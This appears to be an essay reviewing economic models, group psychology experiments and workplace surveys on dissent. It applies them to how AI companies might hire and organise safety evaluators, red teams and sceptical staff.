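Suppose each search costs $10,000 of effort and succeeds a quarter of the time. The neutral investigator needs a bonus of $80,000 to search both sides, and she receives $30,000 on average for $20,000 worth of work. Each advocate needs a bonus of about $53,000 and receives $10,000 on average, so the pair cost the company an average of $20,000. The neutral investigator's average pay rises with the chance that a search succeeds, and once that chance reaches one half, no bonus will persuade her to search both sides.

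*Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that reward the information as well as the decision. Partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents under these contracts. This is relevant to the opponents of AI discussed above, because nobody would have to pay them extra to look for danger.

An AI company already has advocates for release, because its product staff have bonuses, shares and reputations that depend on launches. If the company tells its safety staff to be balanced, delay has no advocate. The model suggests that safety staff should openly argue for delay and leave the case for release to the people who want it.

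However, two of the assumptions fit AI companies badly. The first is that the judge has no stake in the result, but the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have a large one. The system also relies on each advocate being able to find unhelpful evidence that the other hides. If the safety team ran the only test that shows a model to be harmless, the product team may have no way to find out. At the least, both sides would need access to the raw results.

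### Different beliefs make an adviser work harder

Adam Grant argued for hiring people who object to the mission on the grounds that they would notice harms others miss. Che and Kartik deliberately left this benefit out of their model in *Opinions as Incentives* (2009). Their advisers are all equally able and differ only in what they expect to find. The advisers also share the chief's aims, so of the five models, this one is closest to the case of an evaluator who wants the company to succeed but thinks it is underestimating the danger.

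The chief still wants precaution to match the danger, and now the evaluator does too. The scale no longer has ends, and 0 is the level of danger the chief expects, while the evaluator expects μ. Each knows what the other believes, and both are equally uncertain, with variance σ₀². The harder the evaluator chooses to work, the higher her probability p of obtaining a test result s. The result equals the true danger plus an error with variance σ₁². She cannot forge it, but she can hide it and claim that the test was inconclusive.

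The chief and the evaluator would both give the test result a weight of ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²) and the remaining weight to their prior beliefs. After seeing the result, the chief sets precaution at ρs, while the evaluator would prefer ρs + (1 − ρ)μ. The evidence reduces their disagreement from μ to (1 − ρ)μ, and a perfectly accurate test would remove it.

Suppose first that the chief automatically sees any result. The evaluator's gain from obtaining one is

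(σ₀² − σ̃²) + μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²,

where σ̃² is the uncertainty that remains after the test. The part in the first brackets is the benefit of a better-informed decision, which every adviser shares. The rest comes from persuasion. An evaluator who thinks the chief is wrong expects the evidence to move him towards her view, while one who already agrees with him has nobody to persuade. If both variances are 1, a like-minded evaluator gains 0.5 from a result. One who disagrees by a single unit gains 1.25, and will work harder to get it. The chief, of course, expects the evidence to move her towards him.

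If only the evaluator sees the result, she has a reason to hide some findings. Suppose the numbers are the same and the chief believes she had a 60% chance of obtaining a result. In equilibrium, he responds to an "inconclusive" test by lowering precaution to about −0.2, because he suspects she is hiding good news. She does hide any result between about −2.4 and −0.4. She reveals any result above that range. She also reveals any result below it, because it is reassuring enough to convince even her that the chief would otherwise be too cautious. He expects about a third of all possible results to fall in the range she would hide.

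The chief's suspicion gives the evaluator another reason to work for a result. If her test really is inconclusive, he will not believe her, and precaution will fall further below the level she thinks right. Che and Kartik call this the motive to avoid prejudice. In this example, it raises her gain from a result to at least 1.69, more than three times that of a like-minded evaluator.

When an adviser can choose how hard to work, the model implies that the chief always does better to appoint someone who disagrees with him at least slightly. If the disagreement is very small, the loss from results she hides is negligible compared with the gain from her extra effort. If her effort were fixed, he should appoint someone who agrees with him, because she would hide nothing.

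The result doesn't settle how large the difference should be, which limits its use to someone deciding whether to hire an outright opponent. In the basic model, a chief who sees every result does best with the most extreme adviser available. Che and Kartik regard this as unrealistic and discuss two corrections. A chief may ignore evidence that contradicts what he already believes, or take a surprising result as a sign that the adviser is incompetent. An adviser with extreme views expects to find surprising results that the chief will dismiss, so she has less reason to look. Some disagreement is still useful in both cases, as long as the problem is not too severe. Since a chief is quicker to suspect incompetence in someone with no track record, a company might do better to put its strongest sceptics among its most respected researchers.

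The models also give a reason not to let safety staff have a veto. If the chief hands the decision over to the adviser, the adviser no longer has to persuade anyone, so she gains less from a test (0.5 instead of 1.25 in the example above). The chief therefore prefers to keep the decision and appoint someone who mildly disagrees. I think this is a weak argument against a veto at an AI company, because the chief in the model wants only the right level of precaution and always gives good evidence its proper weight, and people propose a veto because they doubt that real chiefs behave this way. It is a better argument for requiring anyone with a veto to publish their evidence when they use it.

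### Staff who have to carry out the decision

Unlike the models so far, the one in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) concerns people who carry out orders rather than advise. The chief has the information and picks a project, and an implementer then decides how hard to work on it. Both care which project is chosen. Disagreement reduces the implementer's motivation, but it can also make the chief pay more attention to the facts.

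Imagine a company that could spend the next six months on a faster launch or on better safeguards. Either may be the right choice, and the chosen project succeeds only if it is the right one and the engineers work at it. The chief's evidence points to the right project with probability q, which is more than one half. He values a successful launch H times as much as successful safeguards. The engineers' effort is proportional to what they expect to gain, and they work h times as hard on the launch as on the safeguards when they think each is equally likely to be right.

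If the evidence favours safeguards, the chief will follow it only when

q/(1 − q) ≥ H × h.

Suppose the evidence is right 70% of the time, which makes the left side about 2.3, and the chief values the launch twice as much as the safeguards (H = 2). If the engineers also prefer the launch, with h = 1.5, the right side is 3 and he ignores the evidence. If they prefer the safeguards by the same margin, h is two-thirds, the right side is about 1.3, and he follows the evidence. His own preferences are the same in both cases, but he knows that engineers who distrust the launch will work on it half-heartedly, which makes it a poor choice when the evidence is also against it.

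His orders also become more credible. When engineers know that he would have chosen the safeguards if the evidence had favoured them, they can infer from an order to launch that it probably didn't. They can then be 70% confident in the project, rather than the 50% they would be if he always chose the launch. But they still put less effort into a launch than enthusiasts would, even when it is the right choice.

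Evaluators mostly don't implement launches, so the model applies better to the engineers and researchers who train and ship the systems. It suggests that a company would lose a check on its chief executive if it hired only keen builders for those jobs and kept its sceptics in the safety team. The check works even if nobody speaks up, but only if the chief cannot easily replace reluctant engineers with keen ones. The few star researchers whom companies compete to hire are harder to replace than most staff.

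### When disagreement helps

Crawford and Sobel seem to recommend an adviser who agrees with the chief, and Che and Kartik one who disagrees, partly because they consider different tasks. Crawford and Sobel's adviser already has her information, and Che and Kartik agree that a like-minded adviser is best when the only problem is getting her to pass it on. A company that runs a fixed list of automated tests is close to this situation. The adviser's motivation matters much more when finding a danger takes weeks of trying to draw it out of an AI model.

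The other part is the distinction between aims and beliefs. Che and Kartik extended their model to an evaluator who wants b more precaution than the chief even when they agree on the facts. If the chief sees all results, her gain from obtaining one is

(σ₀² − σ̃²) + (2ρ − ρ²)μ² + 2ρbμ.

An adviser who wants more precaution than her chief but shares his beliefs doesn't expect the evidence to support more precaution, so she looks no harder for it than an adviser who also shares his aims. If she can keep her results private, she works harder to avoid suspicion, but when their aims differ only slightly, the harm from what she hides roughly cancels the benefit of the extra work. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the chief does worse as her aims move away from his, and better again only when the gap is very large.

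The last term shows how the two kinds of disagreement interact. A person who wants more precaution and also expects to find danger, whom Che and Kartik call a zealot, works hardest of all and hides the most. A person who expects more danger than the chief does but is slightly more willing to tolerate it hides nothing, because the two differences cancel when a result comes in and she and the chief want the same decision. With the earlier numbers, she gains 0.75 from a result, 50% more than a like-minded evaluator. An engineer who fears that a model is dangerous but also badly wants to see it released might fit this description.

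These results give some support to asking safety staff to share the aim of preventing harm while leaving them free to reject the company's strategy. They also suggest that hiring interviews should distinguish between the two kinds of disagreement. Anthropic's question about worthless stock is mainly about aims, because it tests whether the candidate would put safety above money. A question about whether the company is right to build frontier AI mixes both kinds. A candidate who says no because she expects a catastrophe could change her mind, but test results will not persuade one who thinks no company has the right to take such a risk, however small.

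Even a candidate who shares the company's aims may come to favour recommendations that her chief will accept. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a chief who can reject them all. She shares his preferences, except that she puts no value on what he would gain by rejecting them all. She therefore leans towards projects that will look good to him, even when another would be better for both. A safety lead is in much the same position when she has to propose a safeguard to a chief who could launch without one. She may propose a modest filter that he will accept, even when another month of work would be better for both of them.

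### What the models leave out

In all these models, an adviser's value depends on how well she serves the chief's aims. If he cares less about a catastrophe than the public does, an evaluator who communicates with him perfectly may just help him run the risk more efficiently. Shares in the company make this worse. They bring the evaluator's aims closer to the chief's, which is an improvement in Crawford and Sobel's model because he can trust more of what she tells him, but they also move both their aims further from everyone else's.

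The advisers also have no careers to lose, except that in Prendergast's model the boss controls their pay. Suppose we add a penalty for bad news to Che and Kartik's example, so that reporting a result lowers the evaluator's payoff by 1 through lost prospects, twice what a like-minded adviser would gain from obtaining it. If the chief still reads silence as mild good news, the evaluator will now hide every result up to about 0.84, including some that show more danger than he expected. If he doesn't know that his staff are afraid, he will lower precaution when he ought to raise it.

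Most of the models assume that the chief knows which way his adviser leans and can allow for it. A company that rewards applicants for professing belief in its mission gives doubters a reason to hide their doubts, and the chief then cannot discount their advice correctly. The models also leave out the possibility of leaks to journalists or rivals. A chief who fears leaks may show his evaluators less, and they would then have less to report, however hard they were willing to work.

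The models also assume that people want to interpret evidence accurately. Bénabou (2013) dropped this assumption in *Groupthink*, which models groups whose members choose how to interpret and remember public signals, because their expectations about the future affect how they feel now. At a company about to make many of its staff rich, a disturbing test result is unwelcome even to someone who doesn't intend to hide it.

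The hardest problem is a hazard that nobody can verify. In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser can hide a result but cannot fake one, and the chief understands any result he sees. These assumptions are reasonable for a laboratory trial, but much less so for a judgement about whether people could control a system that doesn't exist yet. An evaluator who offers only her judgement is like the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model, and her chief has good reason to discount a warning he knew she would give. She does better if she can turn her judgement into an argument he can check step by step, because Che and Kartik also count a proof or a convincing insight as evidence.

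## Experiments on dissent in groups

The economic models treat dissent as an exchange between an adviser and a chief. A launch review usually includes other people, some with unspoken doubts, and an objection may change what they say or how carefully they think. Psychologists have studied these effects since the 1950s by putting people in small groups and controlling who disagrees.

### One person who breaks the majority

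Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, showed groups of seven to nine male students a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. They answered aloud in seating order. Only one student, near the end of the row, was a real subject. Asch had told the others to give the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People doing this task without such pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reported that his 123 subjects accepted the wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

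In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, about a quarter of the participants never agreed with the majority when it gave a wrong answer. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that 63.2% of the answers went against the majority, so the experiment is also good evidence of independence.

Increasing the size of the majority raised errors only up to a point. One opponent had little effect. Subjects erred 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% against three, but adding more made little further difference. When Asch broke the majority's unanimity by giving the subject one partner who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their previous level.

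The partner reduced the subjects' errors even when he was wrong. In one version he chose a line that was further from the correct length than the majority's, and errors still fell to 9%. A dissenter whose answer was wrong but closer to the correct length than the majority's reduced the majority's effect by only about a third. If this carries over to companies, an engineer with moderate doubts about a launch may find it easier to voice them after a colleague has said that the company should not exist, even if she thinks he is wrong.

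Asch also tested what happened when the partner changed sides or left. In the first six rounds, with a truthful partner, 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent. When the partner then joined the majority, subjects gave in about as often as people who had faced a unanimous group from the start. When he instead left for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. A sceptic who publicly changes sides may therefore discourage the remaining doubters more than one who takes another job. But the partner in the experiment left for an innocent reason, and colleagues of someone who was dismissed would have more to worry about.

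Asch's subjects could see the right answer, but nobody can tell how dangerous an unreleased AI model is just by looking at it. On a question that hard, it is often sensible to give weight to colleagues' views. Asch's experiments are evidence about how people come to hide what they believe, but they don't show whether a dissenter improves a group's judgement when the truth is unclear. Everyone who gave in underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask employees whether they speak their minds.

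### A sincere dissenter and an assigned one

A company that lacks dissenters could appoint one. In 1587, the Catholic Church gave an official, known as the devil's advocate, the job of arguing against each candidate for sainthood. It abolished the traditional office in 1983, and when it later considered Mother Teresa, it heard from Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who actually thought she was a fraud.

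Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the two kinds of critic in a pair of experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, begun in 1998, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss a personal injury claim. They had to choose one of eight levels of compensation, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. All the participants favoured less than $150,000.

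The messages that seemed to come from the rest of the group were prewritten. Two of the other members always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were identical in the last two cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their initial position, and seem to have spent the discussion persuading themselves that it was right.

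The second experiment, which Nemeth published with two colleagues in 2001, tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if people knew what she really believed. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again by computer, and an accomplice typed the dissenting comments from a script. She played either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with her own argument, and one known to believe it. Afterwards each participant suggested as many solutions as possible.

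Only the sincere dissenter led people to suggest more solutions, and more creative ones. The three devil's advocates did equally badly. The third's poor result is the most surprising, because she held the same belief as the sincere dissenter, made the same comments, and everyone knew she meant them. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

Nemeth's explanation is that listeners know a role-player is acting, even when she agrees with her lines, and see no point in trying to change her mind. They also don't see the courage of someone who disagrees without being told to. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, gives a different reason, which is that appointed critics gain little by pressing their case and so often argue it weakly. This cannot explain Nemeth's results, since her critics all used the same script. Outside the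 laboratory, though, a half-hearted devil's advocate would both argue weakly and be seen as acting.

These results add to the doubts about Grant's "Mission Critic", even if the critic sincerely opposes the mission. However, Nemeth measured thoughts and suggestions, and a person who lists arguments on both sides of an injury claim will not necessarily decide on a fairer award. The critics in her experiments also had only arguments to offer, and no documents that the rest of the group had not seen.

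### Disagreement among managers

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, a psychologist now at the University of Göttingen, ran three experiments with Frey and colleagues on what groups choose to read before they decide. Groups preferred information supporting the option they already favoured, and the preference was stronger when more members had chosen that option beforehand. Managers behaved the same way. Groups that agreed were more confident and more committed, which accounted for their stronger preference.

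*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with disagreement from an assigned devil's advocate. The study put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members already preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information, and confidence again explained an important part of the effect.

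Two objections to Nemeth's experiment do not apply to this one, because its participants had jobs in real organisations and its dissenters expressed their own opinions instead of typing from a script. For a safety team, a one-sided search is also more worrying than a one-sided list of thoughts, because a group that is sure a model is safe may never order the test that would show otherwise.

### How a dissenter helps when she is wrong

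Nemeth claims that dissent improves thinking even when the dissenter is mistaken. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested this with a task that has a correct answer.

Groups of three students played the selection committee of an airline that had to hire one of four pilots. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or having a reputation as a know-it-all. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six attributes per candidate. For each weaker candidate, all three students saw the same four good attributes, while the six bad ones were divided among them, two each. For the best candidate, they all saw the three bad attributes, while most of the good ones were divided among them. So to each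 student, the best candidate looked worse (three good attributes and three bad) than the others (four good and two bad). The group could identify the best candidate only by combining its members' information.

The students first stated their preferences in private, and the experimenters used these to form the groups. The results for 135 groups were:

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
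|---|---|---|
| All three prefer the same weaker candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| They disagree, and all three are wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| They disagree, and one prefers the best candidate | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Everyone has all the information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Videotapes of the discussions show how disagreement helped. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes for groups that agreed. The disagreeing groups mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54%, and repeated each item about twice as often. They also spent less of their time going back over facts that everyone already had or that supported what they already thought. In arguing about the wrong candidates, they brought up facts about the right one, and the more they discussed him, the more likely they were to choose him. In one group that agreed, members exchanged no information and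 made their choice after comparing preferences and finding that they matched.

In the pilot task, as in Kovařík's company, the evidence is scattered, though on a smaller scale. The experiment suggests that a launch review is poorly suited to solving this kind of problem when everyone arrives in favour of release. A sceptic could help by making the others explain their reasoning, even if her own theory of the danger was wrong.

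The evidence that groups benefit from a wrong dissenter is weaker than the table suggests. The difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had picked the right pilot, p would have been about 0.11. Assignment to the groups was also only partly random, because the experimenters had to work with the opinions the students held. There is much stronger evidence that groups benefit from having a member who favours the right answer.

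Earlier experiments had mixed results. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who invented this kind of task in 1985, expected conflict to help, but only 12% of their divided groups chose correctly, compared with 24% of those meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that at most 15 of the 57 groups held the preferences that Stasser and Titus had meant to give them. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and others, 50% of groups succeeded when all three members disagreed, but only 5% did when one disagreed with the other two, and none did when all agreed. In the pilot experiment, by contrast, one dissenter against two helped as much as a three-way split. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the evidence for the best option was less clear-cut in 2002, so groups had to exchange more of it to find the answer. If they are right, a lone sceptic may not be enough when the signs of danger are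 weak and scattered, as they often will be with a new model.

The students also had an easier social task than a safety team. The experimenters told them that a correct answer existed and offered a chance to win a music voucher for finding it. None of the students had a prior stake in any of the pilots, whereas a safety team may have to criticize a model that colleagues spent a year training.

### Experiments in which assigned critics did well

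Management researchers view assigned dissent more favorably. They usually compare ordinary consensus-seeking discussion with devil's advocacy and with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found in 1986 that groups with assigned critics did better than groups that sought consensus.

*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) used new data to explain such findings. Groups that used either method of assigned criticism produced better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than their members did on average when working alone. The researchers concluded that the methods make better use of what each member can contribute. Similarly, disagreement in the pilot experiment drew out facts that only one person knew.

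*Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, reports that past research found both methods better than relying on expert advice without any conflict. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), a 1990 review by Schwenk found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game with students and experienced managers, dialectical inquiry produced better long-term planning than either devil's advocacy or consensus. In the course notes *Improving deliberation*,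 Collins describes the research on devil's advocates as mixed and cites a 1996 review by Katzenstein. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite the same review as evidence that the technique works.

Much of the apparent conflict with Nemeth arises because the experiments made different comparisons. Schweiger and his colleagues tested whether an assigned critic is better than none, while Nemeth and the 2002 experiment tested whether an assigned critic is as good as a sincere one. An assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. Nemeth's finding that a devil's advocate hardened people's existing views remains hard to reconcile with Schweiger's results. One possible reason for the difference is that the management methods require a group to examine its assumptions in an orderly way, which may be useful whether or not anyone believes the criticism, whereas Nemeth's participants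 only received some contrary messages.

Nemeth makes an exception for a more demanding kind of assigned criticism. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment firm whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, must spend several days writing a paper on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. She calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent". It takes more work than ordinary devil's advocacy and makes the people who favour the decision argue against it. An AI company could require the same of a product manager who wants to release a model, and would not need to hire sceptics to do so.

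Real and assigned dissent may also work well together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examined the tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Groups of three made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two options. Some groups had agreed at the start and others had not, and some of each were assigned a devil's advocate. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate had a weaker tendency to persist.

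Giving a sincere dissenter the role of devil's advocate removed her influence in Nemeth's second experiment, but the role seems to have helped in the 2009 experiment. The tasks were different, but it may also matter that members of the 2009 groups sincerely disagreed before anyone received a role, so nobody could dismiss the whole dispute as acting.

### How much people dislike the dissenter

Assigning someone to play devil's advocate may not protect her from resentment, although that is the usual reason for doing it. Colleagues who know that a manager asked her to attack the plan should not hold it against her, but Varol (2018), a popular writer who draws on Nemeth's work, reports that groups rated the devil's advocate and the sincere dissenter about equally likeable. If so, a devil's advocate annoys her colleagues as much as a sincere dissenter would, and does less to make them think.

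This is a second-hand report, and likeability ratings from strangers are a poor measure of what would happen to an employee. A manager who finds a critic irritating may still promote her if criticism is part of her job, but may quietly leave her out of the next project if she volunteered it.

People who already share the dissenter's doubts view her more favourably. Asch's subjects felt warm towards the partner who broke with the majority and said that he gave them confidence, though they denied that he was the reason they had held out. A sceptic at an AI company may therefore be unpopular in a meeting but receive grateful messages afterwards. These messages do not help her much if the people who send them stay silent at the next meeting.

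Schulz-Hardt and colleagues favour real disagreement but accept that it makes discussions longer and groups less cohesive, and that some members may lose interest in the task. The researchers suggest that a shared identity can offset these effects when it includes the belief that different opinions lead to better decisions. At an AI company, the shared aim of preventing harm might provide such an identity.

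### Red teams and people who doubt the plan

A red team is a group assigned to attack its own side's plan or product. At AI companies, red teams mostly attack models, for example by trying to extract instructions for making a weapon. Nemeth counts red teaming among the attempts to imitate dissent by role-playing. She doubts that these attempts work, since she thinks they lack authenticity.

Nemeth's doubts seem misplaced for this kind of red team. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous virus, colleagues can repeat the attack and see the same answer, whatever the tester believes. In Nemeth's experiments, people had only the critic's arguments to go on, so the critic's sincerity was one of the few clues to how seriously to take those arguments.

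Her results apply much better to a red team that has to argue that the company should delay its next model by a year, or should not build it. No demonstration will settle that question, and everyone knows that the critics will go back to working on the model afterwards. The exercise may bring out facts and weak assumptions, as it did in the management experiments, but it is unlikely to make the leaders feel that a competent colleague has looked at the same evidence and thinks they are making a terrible mistake.

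A good argument for assigned roles is that the experiments guaranteed a sincere dissenter would speak, either by scripting her comments or by bringing together people who disagreed and had nothing to lose by saying so. A company that hires believers may have no sincere dissenter, or she may keep quiet for fear of harming her career. Without an assigned critic, then, often nobody would dissent, and the management experiments suggest that an assigned critic is better than none. The role also gives a secret doubter an excuse, since she can make the strongest case against a launch and, if the chief executive is angry, truthfully say that it was her job.

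The chief executive can use the same excuse to tell himself that she did not mean it. A company could try to reduce this problem by asking the red team for its strongest case against the plan and separately asking each member, in private and before the discussion, whether they would go ahead. Researchers in the 2006 experiment collected opinions this way to form their groups. If the chief executive learned that four of the six critics believed their own argument, he could not easily treat it as an exercise, and he would not need to know which four. None of these experiments tested this arrangement with employees who feared for their jobs.

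## Surveys and interviews on speaking up, at work in general and in AI firms

An employee who contradicts her manager has to work with him the next day. Strangers in a laboratory seldom face this problem, so researchers have mostly studied its effects by asking employees. The larger studies are of ordinary workplaces, including restaurants, banks and a furniture manufacturer, and two smaller ones are of people who work on AI ethics.

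### What employees keep to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for a business degree. They worked in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, and had been in their jobs for four years on average. The interviewers asked whether they felt comfortable raising problems with their bosses, whether they had ever felt unable to, and why.

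Thirty-four of the 40 had at least once felt unable to raise a problem they thought important. About half generally felt comfortable speaking up, and just under a quarter did not feel comfortable at all. The rest could speak only to certain people or about certain things, and most of them could discuss a task or project but not how the organisation was run. An evaluator in that position would report that a model had helped to plan a cyberattack, but would not say that she thinks the company trains its models too fast.

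The most common unspoken concern, which 15 people mentioned, was that a colleague or boss was bad at the job. Nine had kept quiet about disagreeing with a company policy or decision, and eight about a question of ethics or fairness. One man in finance saw a co-worker being pushed out for no clear reason. He felt he had a moral duty to act, but did nothing. Most people gave more than one reason for their silence:

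| What they feared or believed | Interviewees (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 12 |
| They would damage a relationship | 11 |
| It would make no difference | 10 |
| They would suffer for it, for example by losing a job or a promotion | 9 |
| It would upset or harm someone else | 8 |

The order of the rows means little on its own, since only three more people gave the first reason than the fourth. The sample was not random, and even if it had been, 12 people out of 40 would be compatible with a true figure between about 18% and 45%. But people evidently worried at least as much about what colleagues would think of them as about losing their jobs.

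Milliken and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call speculative. Once coworkers think of an employee as a troublemaker, they assume that any question he asks in a meeting is meant to cause trouble. They trust him less and stop cooperating with him, which makes his job harder, and his poor results then damage his reputation further. He ends up excluded and without a promotion, though perhaps nobody decided to punish him. An evaluator would be especially vulnerable to this, because she needs engineers to explain how they trained a model and to fix the faults she finds.

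Employees also learned from one another what not to say. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and felt just as uncomfortable about raising it. A few had learned from their own experience. A man in information systems raised a concern about some policies and was told to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He said that this had turned him into a "yes man". A colleague's experience could also have a small chilling effect, even when nobody was fired. A woman in finance had only heard that the boss had bluntly dismissed a colleague's complaint, and she concluded that complaining would get her nowhere and harm her reputation.

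The interviewees were fairly young and were recalling past events. Milliken and colleagues suspect that business students would rather seem outspoken, so the true amount of silence may be higher. But people who volunteer for a half-hour interview about speaking up may feel obliged to produce an example. No one checked whether the unspoken concerns were justified or important. One, about a favourite of the boss who had spent three hours at the opera, probably mattered little to the company.

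For most of these employees, telling the boss about a problem went beyond their job, whereas AI companies pay safety evaluators to do it. That should make it easier for an evaluator to report a bad result, but not to dispute her manager's conclusions from it.

### How managers rate people who challenge them

Employees' fear of speaking up seems to have some basis. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris, a management researcher at the University of Texas, distinguished "challenging" voice, which is meant to change a policy or practice, from "supportive" voice, which defends it. In one field study and two experiments, he found that managers rated challengers as worse performers and were less willing to back their ideas.

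According to *Upward Communication*, the Institute for Public Relations' summary of the paper, the field study used data from store managers and their supervisors at 281 restaurants. People who supported existing practices received better ratings, and those who challenged them received poor ratings more often. This result alone doesn't show that speaking up lowered anyone's rating, because weak performers may complain more, and staff at a badly run restaurant have more to complain about.

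The experiments partly address this problem. In the first, 45 business students and working professionals each played a manager and read material from an employee who either challenged or supported the way things were done. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas. In the second, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how a small chain of bookshops should supply its new music departments. Here too, members who challenged received lower ratings and less support for their suggestions. Temporary managers in an experiment may judge more hastily than real ones, but the restaurant ratings show a similar pattern.

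A manager may give a challenger a low rating without being vindictive, because someone who wants to reopen a settled policy makes work for everybody and may be wrong. The low loyalty ratings are harder to defend. A complaint can be a sign of loyalty in Hirschman's sense, but the managers in the experiment took it as a sign of disloyalty.

More recent research suggests that leaders also draw conclusions about an employee's goals. NC State University's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025) describes a field study and an experiment using imagined scenarios. The researchers predicted that leaders would feel threatened by followers who challenge them and give those followers less power, but would take support as evidence that a follower shares their goals. The results mostly agreed. If leaders of AI companies react in the same way, an evaluator's boss may think she doesn't believe in the mission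 because she objects to a launch, even if she does believe in it. Hiring only people who believe in the mission would then do little to make their objections welcome.

The same researchers expected leaders to feel less threatened by a challenge from someone who had helped them personally. An evaluator who has spent months helping a product manager fix his model may therefore be freer to contradict him than a reviewer he has never met. But she also risks losing that relationship, which was the second most common worry in the 2003 interviews.

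Although some studies find that speaking up harms employees, Burris et al. (2022) review others in which supervisors gave higher ratings to employees who spoke up, apparently as a reward for doing more than their jobs required. The findings may differ partly because researchers count different things as speaking up. A suggestion for a better rota and an objection to the company's strategy are both "voice", and a manager could easily welcome the suggestion and resent the objection. When safety staff dissent, they are nearly always objecting to the company's strategy.

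### Teams in which people admit mistakes

Fear of speaking up varies within a single organisation. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies teams, noticed this among hospital nurses. A nurse on one team said she was never afraid to tell the manager about a drug error, because such errors were too serious to hide. A nurse on another team at the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined psychological safety as a shared belief among a team's members that they can safely take interpersonal risks. She measured it at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She surveyed 496 people and received replies from 427, in 51 sales, production, management and product development teams. They rated how far they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and "If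 you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". They also rated how often their team engaged in learning behaviors such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and trying new methods. Another 135 managers, who received the teams' work, rated the teams' learning and performance.

Teams that felt safer reported much more of this learning behaviour. Psychological safety alone accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in their own ratings of their learning behaviour, and 35% of the variation in outside managers' ratings. The second figure is the better guide, because people who like their team may rate it highly on everything. Teams that reported more learning also received higher performance ratings from the people who received their work.

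The survey took place at a single time, so it cannot show whether feeling safe leads people to discuss their mistakes or whether discussing mistakes without suffering for it leads people to feel safe. Both could easily be true.

Edmondson also asked whether members thought their team was capable of achieving its goals. She expected people to reveal an error only if they thought that nobody would reject them for it and that the team could make good use of the information. Confidence in the team predicted learning less well than psychological safety did. Once she took safety into account, confidence no longer helped to predict the teams' own ratings of their learning, though it still helped to predict the outsiders' ratings. These results don't establish that futility matters less than fear, because her measure of confidence was less reliable and a team can think itself very capable while doubting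 that senior managers will listen.

Teams felt safer when they had adequate resources, information and rewards. The evidence that a supportive leader also helped was weaker. AI safety teams depend for computing power and staff on the executives they may have to contradict, so a chief executive who cuts a safety team's budget may make its members more guarded as well as less productive.

Most of the survey questions were about admitting errors, asking for help and improving the team's methods, which are easier than telling a chief executive that his plan is wrong. Members of a safety team may admit their mistakes to one another but still not challenge the chief executive. Edmondson also points out that people in a close-knit group may be less willing to disagree.

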